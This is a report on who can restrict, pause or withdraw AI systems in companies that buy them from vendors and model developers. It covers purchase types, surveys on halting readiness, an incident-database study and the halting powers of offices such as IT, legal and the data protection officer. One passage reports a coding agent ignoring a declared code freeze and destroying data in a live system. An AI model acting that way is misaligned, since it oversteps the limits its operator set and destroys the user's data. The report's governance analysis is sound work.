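# Who can halt an AI system in a company that buys its models

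## What a company buys, and what halting it involves

Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly buy it. A bank that wants software to answer its customers usually buys a product rather than training a model, the very large set of learned numbers that turns a question into an answer. The seller often rents the model from another company. When such a system starts doing harm, the people responsible for it often cannot inspect how it works, and another company may control whether it can be shut down.

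### The chain behind a purchase

The model developer trains the model and usually hosts it, which means running it on computers the developer controls and answering requests over the internet. The vendor builds a product around the model and sells it. The deployer uses that product in its own work (the EU's AI Act uses the same word). The people affected, such as job applicants or borrowers, usually had no say in the purchase.

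*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. Starting from 36 model providers, the study extracted such links from more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations. The resulting map looks more like a network than a line, since one firm can be cloud host, model developer and vendor at once. The map has gaps because private deals do not show up in public documents.

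*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) states that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages itself, which matters for halting. The vendor knows what instructions its product sends to the model but may know little about how the developer trained it. The deployer knows its customers but little about the instructions or the training. Yet the deployer puts the model to work where harm can occur, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

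In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examine a hiring tool built on another company's language model. The tool's maker cannot pass on information that the model developer does not disclose. The company deploying the tool may then struggle to oversee it meaningfully, and the applicant bears the consequences. The paper analyses legal duties and information flows; it does not measure how often oversight fails.

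### Four kinds of purchase

How much a deployer can do depends heavily on what it bought.

| Purchase | What the buyer can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, called by the company's own software | Everything it sends and receives | Its own software, its instructions to the model, the choice of model | Its own calls to the model |
| Finished product | The outputs and records the vendor shows it | The settings the vendor offers | Its own staff's access and its own data feeds |
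| AI feature added to software already in use | Often just the output on the screen | A few administrator settings | The feature, if the vendor provides a setting for it |
| Downloaded weights, run by the company itself | Inputs, outputs and the model's internal numbers | The model itself, and when to update it | Everything, down to the machine |

A company that calls a hosted model from its own software can stop using it, because its engineers can stop the calls, but the company doesn't control the model itself. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Buying through an intermediary changes the terms. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days as its standard notice in its *Model Support Policy*. Under its *Retired models policy*, the data platform Databricks began redirecting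 calls for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 19 November 2026. Customers who did nothing still had a working system, but it ran on a different model. For whoever is responsible for the system, this may be worse than a failure, because people are more likely to notice a failure.

Databricks at least published the swap, whereas nobody tells the deployer about a silent change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that a provider can alter a model's weights (its learned numbers), its safety rules or the systems that serve it while customers' software keeps calling the same address.

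A deployer that buys a finished product is affected by the developer's decisions through the vendor. Make, for example, is a service for building automated workflows. When Anthropic set a retirement date for two Claude models, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users that any workflow still using those models would fail from that day. The buyer of a product may not know which company runs the model. Microsoft's *AI models overview* distinguishes models that Microsoft hosts from those run by "subprocessors", outside companies that handle customers' data as part of the service.

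An AI feature can also arrive in software the company bought years ago for something else. In January 2026 Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers of its office software outside the EU, EFTA and the UK. Only a global administrator, who holds the most powerful type of account, can switch them off, and doing so disables some features. The head of the department that uses the feature may not have that type of account.

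OpenAI's models followed in July. According to Microsoft's notice of 9 July, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the setting would be off at first and turn on automatically after 15 days unless an administrator chose "No users". Berry (2026), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, reports that the models went live for eligible customers on 24 July. Choosing "No users" cut off only the models running on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's software could still use the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in its own cloud.

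A company has the most control when it downloads a model's weights and runs its own copy on machines it controls, because nobody upstream can retire or alter that copy. It loses this advantage if it pays someone else to run the same open model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly queries to 189 hosted models over more than four months. These revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Punzi and colleagues point out that even an open model's workings remain hard to follow, so a company that runs its own copy can turn it off but may be no better than other buyers at telling when to.

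### Restriction, pause and withdrawal

A halt is any deliberate stop or cutback of a system in use. The mildest kind is a restriction, which keeps the system running under tighter limits. For example, a company might have an employee approve each output before it goes out. A pause takes the system out of use with the option of bringing it back, while a withdrawal removes it permanently.

People blur these terms in everyday language. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technology, recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so "withdrew" both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after adding a filter against a known way around the safeguards.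 In this report's terms, that was a pause followed by a restriction. For a company whose product ran on one of those models, it was also a halt the company had neither ordered nor prepared for.

To restrict a system, the person deciding needs enough staff to do the checking, or the restriction soon becomes a formality. To pause it, they need some idea of what would justify ending the pause. To withdraw it, they need to find a permanent replacement or decide to stop doing the work it did.

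### What a halt needs

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misleads, because a switch is only a device and stopping is something institutions do. He breaks a stop into the technical means, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and the question of whose knowledge counts. For a company, it is convenient to combine the last two as knowledge that something is wrong, and to add a fallback, a way of getting the work done while the system is halted. Perez discusses fallbacks separately, among the preparations for a stop that fails or does damage of its own, but a manager deciding whether to halt a system has to consider the fallback together with the other three parts.

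Halting authority is the recognised right to order a halt and have it obeyed, not just to recommend one. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows what happens when nobody has that authority. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years while researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. There was no technical obstacle to stopping, since a court could have left the score out of the file. In Perez's account, the program had become part of the process without any body set up to review, suspend or withdraw it. However, Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and allowed the scores with cautionary limits, so one could also say that a body with some power considered the matter and declined to stop it.

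Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, had the authority to stop his coding agent from making changes but no technical means to enforce the order. A coding agent is an AI system that takes several steps by itself and acts through tools. Lemkin declared a freeze on changes in conversation with the agent, but nothing blocked its commands, and it destroyed data in his live system. Entrepreneur UK's *Why AI doesn't create bad decisions, it just exposes them faster* blames the set-up, because an experimental tool had standing access to the live system and nobody had built it to obey a freeze. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

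Even administrators who are entitled and able to restrict an AI system need to know when something is wrong. In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat assistant summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential, because the rules they had set up to keep such emails away from it did not work. Customers began reporting the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft started rolling out a fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. In a statement reprinted by the news site DIGIT, Microsoft said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that the user had written the emails. That narrows the harm, but a company that trusted its own settings still had no reason to restrict the assistant.

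The lack of a fallback is easiest to see in an unplanned outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two. Backspace's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026) asks who then answers the phone at a company that has handed its customer conversations to such tools. Backspace sells telephone and internet lines, so it has an interest in the answer, and it names no company whose customers were left without help. But if nobody can do the work by hand, a deliberate halt creates the same gap as an outage, and a manager who knows this will be slow to order one.

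### A lender and its assistant

The company and figures in this example are invented. A lender buys a finished product from a vendor, an assistant that writes to customers who have fallen behind on their repayments. The product runs on a model hosted by a third company, the model developer. The assistant sends 1,000 messages an hour, or 10,000 in a ten-hour day. Normally 1% of them are wrong, which is 10 an hour or 100 a day. A wrong message might give a mistaken balance or offer a repayment plan that the lender does not have.

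An hour's pause on a normal day prevents 10 wrong messages but holds back 990 correct ones, some of which people need in order to avoid further charges, so the lender can't treat the presence of errors alone as a reason to halt. Suppose a silent change raises the error rate to 5% at the start of the day, so that the assistant sends 50 wrong messages an hour. The lender will have misinformed 50 customers if it notices after one hour, and 500 if it notices at closing time. The number depends mostly on how quickly somebody finds out and whether that person can act.

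The lender's system owner, the named person who answers for the assistant, is the head of collections. She can read the messages but not the vendor's instructions to the model, and neither she nor the vendor can see what the developer has recently changed. The first person to encounter a mistake is a customer, who may not know the correct balance and has no power over the assistant. Perez describes this division as typical of AI agents, where whoever has the legal authority to stop the system may lack the technical means, and whoever is best placed to recognise the danger may have neither the authority nor the means.

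Any company in the lender's position therefore has to ask who has the authority to halt the system, within the company and along the supply chain behind it, and whether it can meaningfully oversee a model that it cannot inspect.

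## What surveys and incident records show about who stops AI

Evidence about who halts AI systems comes mostly from public incident records and from surveys in which people describe their own organisations. Press releases and headlines have exaggerated some of the survey results, so the respondents' exact answers matter.

### Whether staff know how to stop a system

In early 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and privacy professionals, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. More than half did not know (ISACA, 2026). ISACA published the 681 European responses separately in *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026).

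| Answer | Worldwide | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know how quickly they could halt a system | 56% | 59% |
| Could halt it quickly | 32% (within 60 minutes) | 21% (within 30 minutes) |
| Did not know who would be responsible if AI caused harm | 20% | 20% |
| Named the board or executives as responsible | 28% | 38% |
| Humans approve most AI actions before they take effect | 36% | 40% |

Another 7% of the worldwide group thought a halt would take more than an hour. The European figure for a quick halt looks lower partly because its time limit is shorter.

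ISACA infers from the European answers that most organisations could leave a faulty AI system running for over half an hour. The answers don't establish that, because a privacy officer who doesn't know how to stop the system may have an engineering colleague who can do it in a minute. Still, a company would expect the people surveyed to help in an incident. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI, and only 12% said it had one and tested it regularly. Most of those who answered "within 60 minutes" were therefore probably estimating. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it gains if companies believe they are unprepared.

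Even an hour can be too long to take to stop a system. In the lender's case, the assistant sends 50 wrong messages in the hour after the silent change. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), the technology consultant Sultan Meghji recalls that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million within 45 minutes in 2012 after accidentally restarting a dormant trading program.

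ISACA asked who would be responsible for harm, not who could order a halt. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology, and 13% the head of information security. A board may well be responsible for a system even if it would need days to meet and discuss it.

The headline of the American Banker article is wrong, although the article describes the survey question correctly. The 72% figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, at institutions ranging from small community banks to some of the largest. It asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and gave them four options. About 34% chose "model kill-switch protocols" and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators,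 while the rest chose putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks. The 72% combines the first two groups, and more than half of the people in it chose reporting.

About a third of these bankers (34%), many of them senior, think stopping a model is the part of incident response their bank does worst. This doesn't show that a third of banks lack a kill switch, because everyone had to name a weakest area. A bank with a well-rehearsed shutdown could name it if the other three areas were in better order, while a bank with no way to stop its models could name reporting instead. Wolters Kluwer (2026) made this mistake in its press release, which described these respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

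Wolters Kluwer also asked the bankers which risk from outside AI vendors was hardest to manage. Ongoing monitoring and the detection of drift, a change in a model's performance over time, was chosen by 35%, and the transparency of the vendor's model by 27%. These answers concern knowing when to halt, which Meghji also considers the harder problem. He told American Banker that most institutions using AI have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done.

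### Companies that say they have stopped an AI agent

Many large companies have halted at least one AI system, if a survey by Sinch (2026) is a fair guide. Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services that companies use to reach their customers, announced in May 2026 that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent because of a governance failure. Rolling back an agent usually means returning to an earlier version or way of working.

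Sinch commissioned and paid for the survey. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an outside panel recruited 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries. They worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and all were responsible for their company's use of AI in customer communications. Sinch excluded companies that neither used AI for this purpose nor planned to.

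The survey question in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) was whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". A company that restored an earlier version for an afternoon would count the same as one that withdrew its agent permanently, and one such case at any time in the past was enough.

The press release is also unclear about which companies the 74% covers. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) applies the figure to companies that had put an agent into use, and only 62% of those surveyed had one running. By those figures, about 46% of all the companies surveyed had halted an agent. The most common reason was leaks of personal data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand.

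The rollback rate was 81% among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which catches failures that other companies miss. That may be right, but the question covered any agent a company had ever run, so companies that have run many agents for years have also had more chances to roll one back. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that he saw the rollbacks as almost a positive, since companies were testing and adjusting their tools. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that companies need to improve theirs.

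In Sinch's survey, 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. Either the business side never hears about some halts, or the two groups mean different things by a rollback. The difference matters to a company that buys its AI because the system owner often works on the business side, as the lender's head of collections does, and she might not hear that engineers had switched her assistant back to an older version. Sinch's answer options cover the reason for a rollback, but not who ordered it or whether the company built or bought the agent.

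### What stopped AI in reported incidents

Perez studied harms instead of companies. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI that a non-profit organisation maintains. It held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to work out his coding rules, then had the other 1,400 coded. He dropped 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

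Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each read the same reports without seeing the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. They agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central and in 80% on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on feasibility.

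Because most incidents involved no stop, two coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, and here it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, as "no stop" does here. He settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed the coding of five, where both models had apparently made the same mistake.

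In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. That result does not depend much on the disputed cases. The rate was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and it rises to about 86% if every disputed case is counted as having no stop. Institutions made most of the 241 stops.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
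| An order from an agency or another part of government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, acting in real time | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its own chatbot, Tay, offline within a day of its release in 2016 because it was producing racist and antisemitic messages. In 2021, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. The following year, a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

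Perez's 80% is a share of reported incidents, while Sinch's 74% is a share of companies, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. A company that paused one agent once is included in Sinch's 74%, even if nobody stopped any of its agents' other errors.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether somebody could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. He judged that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In another 506, somebody had the technical means to stop the system, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make others use them. In the remaining 126, the technology needed to stop the system did not exist.

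One of the 506 is COMPAS, a program for scoring defendants that nobody was responsible for withdrawing. Perez sees the same gap in the rules, since only seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies he reviewed contain a binding requirement to stop a system.

Authority is missing so often because most of the harms in the database are false, biased or fabricated outputs and the damage that follows from them. Somebody can usually take the content or the service offline, but nobody can require them to. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but absent, authority was what was missing in 92% of those with economic harm, 90% with harm to society and 83% with harm from information, but only 20% with physical harm. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky, and no legal order could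 have stopped the car in time.

Agents show a similar pattern, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology missing in 30. But 15 of those 30 were vehicles, 8 were robots, and only 6 were software agents, so there is very little evidence about the kind of agent a company buys to send messages or change records. Agents were also stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that do not act by themselves. Perez does not settle why agents were stopped more often, and he warns that the models were least reliable in judging how autonomous a system was.

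The 506 figure also depends on a rule that Perez set before coding began. When people spread AI-generated fakes through online platforms, the models had to classify the missing piece as legal, on the ground that there was no duty to take the material down. Claude's reasoning cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases and Codex's in 322. Perez acknowledges how much the result depends on it. The rule is reasonable for a study of law, but a fake video posted by a stranger has little in common with a faulty assistant that a company has bought and can disconnect.

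Moreover, the authority Perez describes often belongs to an outsider, such as a court that could force an operator to act. If a company could shut down its own system but no law requires it to, one coder might call that stop available, and another might call it absent because nobody can compel it. The two models disagreed over this boundary in 273 of the 972 incidents, and where no other rule applied, Perez treated the stop as available but unused. The 506 cases are therefore not 506 companies in which no manager had the authority to halt the system. Deployers will often be able to shut down a system without being legally required to, so the 340 unused stops may be closer to a buyer's usual failure.

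### Halts that the records miss

If the lender's head of collections spots a few wrong balances and pauses the assistant, journalists probably won't write about it and the incident won't reach the database. Perez recognises this bias and notes that the database includes some near harms, but nobody knows what share of all AI incidents it captures. His 80% describes incidents that became public, and the rate inside companies could be much lower.

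The coding rules leave out other halts that matter to a deployer. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, who suffered minor bruises, and then resumed its patrol. The mall, which was the deployer, took its robots out of service within days, but Perez codes the incident as "no stop" because the harm was already complete. This coding suits a study of whether anything interrupted the harm, but a company that pauses a system after an incident usually does so to prevent the next one. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its driverless tests as a stop, although it came after one of Uber's cars had killed a pedestrian.

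Even for the 76 private stops, we can't tell how often a buyer acted. Perez's coding scheme included the actor who triggered each stop, but he did not score it separately. He therefore puts a developer that withdraws a model, a vendor that disables a feature and a deployer that stops using a product in the same group. In both of the private stops he describes, Tay and Uber's test cars, companies halted their own systems.

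Neither the surveys nor the incident study traces how an order to stop an AI system moves through a company. For example, the lender's head of collections might ask the IT department to disconnect the assistant. IT might refuse until the vendor confirms a fault, and three hours later the vendor might pause the assistant itself. A colleague at the lender could still have told ISACA that a halt takes less than an hour. A survey like Sinch's would count the lender as having rolled back an agent, and Perez would count the pause as a private stop if a newspaper reported it. None of these records would show that the person responsible for the system had been unable to stop it. Interviews with companies' responsible AI staff come closer to showing this.

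## What each office in the company can and cannot stop

People who work on making AI safe and fair inside companies tend to say they lack support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, based on interviews, surveys or workshops with people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work a lower priority than developing AI. Responsible-AI teams were short of staff, and many had to fit their checks into deadlines and budgets that product teams had set. Some of their jobs were insecure, and leaders often resisted their advice when it would cost money or delay a launch.

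A count of studies that mention a problem can't show how many companies have it. Deng and colleagues also found some improvement since about 2023, as companies have created more specialised posts and made some tests routine. Most of the research concerns older predictive models rather than systems that generate text. Researchers have studied engineers, designers and responsible-AI specialists far more than product managers, lawyers, compliance officers, executives and procurement staff. In a company that buys its AI, these less-studied staff are the most likely to deal with a halt, so for many offices the best available guide is what the job normally allows.

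### Who advises and who decides

Joseph Wallace, who directs data and AI governance at the software company Adobe, argues in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that most companies have plenty of advisers but nobody with the authority to stop a harmful model. Ethics officers, governance councils and responsible-AI teams can flag a problem, recommend a response or pass it upwards, but they generally can't shut anything down. He says that decision belongs to somebody whose main job is to release products and meet revenue targets.

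*Nobody Is Incentivized to Do AI Governance (Yet)* (Wallace, 2026) explains this through incentives. Suppose a product team wants to release a feature that uses customer data in a way that is allowed but deserves a second look. The governance team asks for a review, which takes three weeks, and the product manager misses a target. Someone gets a bad appraisal because of the delay, though no one would have lost a job over the data. After enough episodes like this, people treat governance as a burden to avoid. Wallace concludes that hardly anyone with a revenue target wants a colleague who can slow them down.

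Wallace argues from experience and gives no figures, though the review by Deng and colleagues supports much of what he describes. But both are mainly about companies that make AI products, and the lender's head of collections doesn't sell her assistant. If she pauses it, her team falls behind, but no customer stops paying for a product. Her own department also gets the complaints about wrong balances if she leaves it running. She may therefore be readier to stop than Wallace's product manager, unless she promised her superiors savings when she asked for the money to buy the assistant.

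Adobe has given every AI system a named owner and set up a central steering committee, which reports to the company's trust and security organisation instead of the product team. The person who may have to refuse a release therefore doesn't report to the person who benefits from it. This separation is sensible, but Wallace credits the committee with "escalation authority", which is less than the power to stop a system. By his own argument, escalating a problem helps only if it reaches someone who can decide. He doesn't say who that is at Adobe, or describe a case in which the committee halted a system.

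Adobe also trains its own models, including its Firefly image generators, so its staff can change them or switch them off. A buyer that copied the structure would gain an independent say in how it uses a product, but no power over the vendor's model.

### The business owner

In a company that buys AI, the owner of a system is often the manager whose department uses it, and she sees the outputs and the complaints. She can normally change whatever settings the vendor offers and tell her staff to stop using the system. She usually needs IT to cut its connections to other systems.

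The best reason for leaving the decision with the head of collections is that she knows how much harm a pause does. On the day of the silent change, an hour's pause would prevent 50 wrong messages and delay 950 correct ones, so it would be worthwhile if a wrong message did more than 19 times as much harm as a delayed correct one. On a normal day, with 10 wrong messages and 990 correct ones, a wrong message would have to do more than 99 times as much harm. An engineer or a lawyer would struggle to estimate the harm from a late message, but she knows how many customers will face a charge if a reminder reaches them tomorrow.

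Central control can also backfire. MIT CISR, a research centre at the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a financial firm it calls FinCo that went from unchecked use of generative AI to paralysis. Unapproved use then returned. MIT Sloan says more generally that too much governance creates bottlenecks and drives people to tools their employer hasn't authorised. A central office that halts systems too readily may end up knowing less about the AI its colleagues use.

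However, the business owner knows the effects of a delay much better than the harm from a wrong message. She sees a delay in her own targets, while a wrong message harms customers, some of whom never find out that their balance was wrong. Duffus and May (2026) note in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that people in collections are often in distress when the AI contacts them. Both writers work for Wolters Kluwer, which surveyed bankers who ranked collections as the function where AI was most likely to harm customers.

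Her knowledge is therefore a strong reason to consult her before a long pause or a withdrawal, but a weaker reason to make her the only person who can order a short pause, which is less disruptive and easy to reverse.

### IT operations and security

IT operations can often cut the assistant off faster than anyone else because it runs the accounts, connections and data feeds that people and other software use to reach the assistant. It usually waits to be asked. An engineer may restart a broken system on her own initiative, but the collections department would object if she disconnected one that seemed to be working. She can see from the traffic and failed requests whether the assistant is running, but not whether the balances in its messages are right. Wallace lists uptime, the share of time a system is available, among the measures companies use to judge engineers, so a deliberate halt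 may count against them as a breakdown would.

IT staff have different permissions, so an engineer on the night shift may have to wake the global administrator to turn off some AI features.

Security teams come closest to having a recognised emergency power. Many companies let them lock an account or isolate a machine during an attack and explain afterwards. This authority normally covers attacks and leaks, so the lender's security team could act at once if the assistant started sending customers' files to strangers. But the team would probably get no alert if the assistant misstated balances, and it might have no authority to stop the assistant.

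Security staff get credit for preventing breaches and lose little when work stops, so they may want to halt a system sooner than the rest of the company would. A committee that reports to them, like Adobe's, works among people who are used to halting systems. But it may also adopt their priorities and focus more on leaks than on wrong answers.

### Risk, legal and procurement

Banks and insurers often employ model validators, specialists who test a model independently of the people who built or bought it. They can refuse approval, attach conditions or withdraw approval later, but somebody else has to turn the system off. They can test a bought product's outputs but rely on the vendor's documents for the rest. Duffus and May warn that companies often check a vendor's outputs but not how the vendor produces them. They also point out that US banking regulators left generative AI out of their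 revised guidance on model risk in April 2026, so the usual mandate of a bank's validators may not clearly cover a system like the lender's assistant.

Legal and compliance staff mostly advise, although some companies require their signature before a launch. Their advice carries weight because few managers want a written record showing that they ignored a warning that something was illegal. Deng and colleagues report that responsible-AI staff often invoke the risk of breaking regulations to win support for their work. Lawyers and compliance officers tend to hear about a fault late, after complaints have accumulated or a regulator has written to the company. They may advise for or against a halt, because it reduces the company's legal exposure from further errors but may also breach promises to its own customers.

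Procurement has most of its power before the company signs, when it can refuse to buy or insist on different terms. Afterwards it can enforce the contract, hold back a renewal and press the vendor to act. Duffus and May argue that a named owner has no real authority over a vendor's system unless the contract grants it. Procurement staff know what the contract allows. They may also receive the vendor's change notices, which the system owner never sees unless somebody forwards them. Procurement staff are often judged on price, so they have little to gain from a halt that leaves the company paying for a product it isn't using.

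### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on how they handle personal data and checks that they do so lawfully. The lender's assistant uses customers' names, debts and payment histories, so a lender in the EU would have to involve this officer. The officer would also be concerned with a wrong balance, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

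The GDPR's *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires a company to involve the officer in all data protection issues, properly and in good time. The company must also give the officer the resources the job needs and access to personal data and the operations that use it. Nobody may tell the officer how to carry out the job's tasks, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties, provided they don't create a conflict of interests.

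Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's full name, sets out the minimum tasks:

- informing and advising the company and its staff about their obligations
- monitoring whether the company follows data protection law and its own policies, including through training and audits
- advising, when asked, on data protection impact assessments, which examine the risks of a planned use of data, and monitoring how the company carries them out
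- cooperating with the supervisory authority, the regulator that enforces the GDPR
- acting as the regulator's contact point

That list includes no power to halt anything. Thomas Helbing's *Tasks of the Data Protection Officer*, a legal commentary, concludes that the officer can't issue instructions or enforce the law, and need not report infringements to the regulator unprompted. The lender's officer could tell the chief executive that the assistant should stop, and could consult the regulator, which can ban a use of data, but the officer could not order IT to disconnect the assistant.

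Wallace says that whoever stops a model needs authority, standing and job security. The data protection officer already has unusual job security, so a company might want to give that officer a veto as well. Whether it can do so safely depends on what counts as a conflict of interests, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered in 2023.

The case concerned an employee of the German company X-FAB Dresden, whom the court called FC. He chaired the company's works council, the elected body that represents staff, and from June 2015 he was also data protection officer for X-FAB and related companies. The companies removed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia. FC sued to keep the post and won in two German courts. X-FAB appealed to the Federal Labour Court, which asked the CJEU to interpret the GDPR.

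In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that a data protection officer may have other duties, but none that could impair the officer's own functions. The officer can't take on tasks that involve determining "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the officer has to review them independently. National courts must decide case by case whether an officer's duties conflict, looking at how the organisation works and what rules apply. The CJEU also let Germany keep its law that a company needs just cause to remove an officer, as long as the law doesn't protect an officer who is no longer independent.

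The German court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, then ruled against FC in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023). It held that chairing the works council was incompatible with serving as data protection officer, and that the conflict justified removing him as officer. DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* explains that a works council handles personal data itself and sometimes decides which data to use and how. FC would have had to check decisions his own council had made.

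Both courts' reasoning suggests several problems with a veto over an AI system, though neither court considered one. An officer with a veto would soon negotiate conditions, such as approving the assistant only if it no longer has access to customers' payment histories. The officer would later have to review a method they had helped to choose. Colleagues would probably take the officer's silence as approval. Even a halt would change how the company uses data, because employees who phoned the customers instead would need lists, notes and perhaps recordings.

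A data protection officer who stops an AI assistant because it misstates debts doesn't choose its replacement. The lender can still pick any lawful alternative, and the stop could count as a forceful kind of monitoring. Article 39 of the GDPR sets only the officer's minimum tasks, so a company may add others.

A general right to approve or refuse AI systems would probably compromise the data protection officer's independence, since it would draw the officer into designing them. The company could more easily defend giving the officer a right to order a short emergency pause on data protection grounds, after which somebody else decides what to do. It can also avoid the question by requiring the system owner to answer the officer's advice in writing and giving another manager the power to order a pause.

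### Chief data officers and chief AI officers

A chief data officer is an executive who decides how the company collects, organises and uses its data, including for business purposes. The title is similar to that of data protection officer, but the job is very different. One person should not hold both posts, because a chief data officer's ordinary work largely involves choosing the objectives and methods that a data protection officer has to review. Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes?* gives chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of the same conflict.

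The GDPR doesn't give a chief data officer any special protection, so the chief executive can overrule or dismiss one. But the X-FAB ruling doesn't prevent a company from giving a chief data officer the authority to halt AI systems. Wallace writes that the chief data officer is often the only person whose job description mentions accountability for governance. He recommends adding AI governance to other people's performance reviews, documenting the company's riskiest system in full, and showing the board each quarter how many of the company's AI systems are under governance. These steps would make gaps more visible and might change incentives, but none would let the chief data officer stop a system.

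If a company appoints a chief AI officer mainly to spread the use of AI, every halt counts against that officer's record. The same officer may be the only person with a list of all the systems in use, which helps when a fault in one vendor's model affects several products. According to Duffus and May, many banks can't produce an up-to-date list.

### Committees, chief executives and boards

An AI committee brings together people who each know part of the problem, but it seldom works fast. Wallace jokes that when governance staff escalate a problem, the committee will schedule a meeting for next quarter, and Duffus and May argue that committees with shared accountability tend to stall when speed matters. Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards for algorithms are rare and often lack clear authority or resources. A committee may still be useful after a pause, when the company has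 time to hear from several offices about whether to restart the system. However, some committee members may run departments that depend on it.

The chief executive can order almost any halt and expect people to obey, but is the last to hear of a fault, usually in summary and often through managers who would prefer to keep the system running. The board oversees the executives and can demand that a system stop, but seldom within hours. Because boards and chief executives have to weigh revenue and savings against lawsuits and the company's reputation, they are better suited to deciding whether to withdraw a system than whether to pause it for an hour.

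### Front-line staff

At the lender, employees who answer the phones will probably be the first to hear that balances are wrong. Each can correct one customer's record or decline to forward one message. Few companies would let them stop the assistant for everybody, and they can't tell from a single call whether an error is ordinary or the start of a pattern. A halt also means more manual work for them, and an employee who raises a false alarm may annoy a manager.

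Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem among data annotators, the workers who label the examples used to train models. Studies found that annotators could notice bias but had few ways to report it, partly because many worked through intermediary firms.

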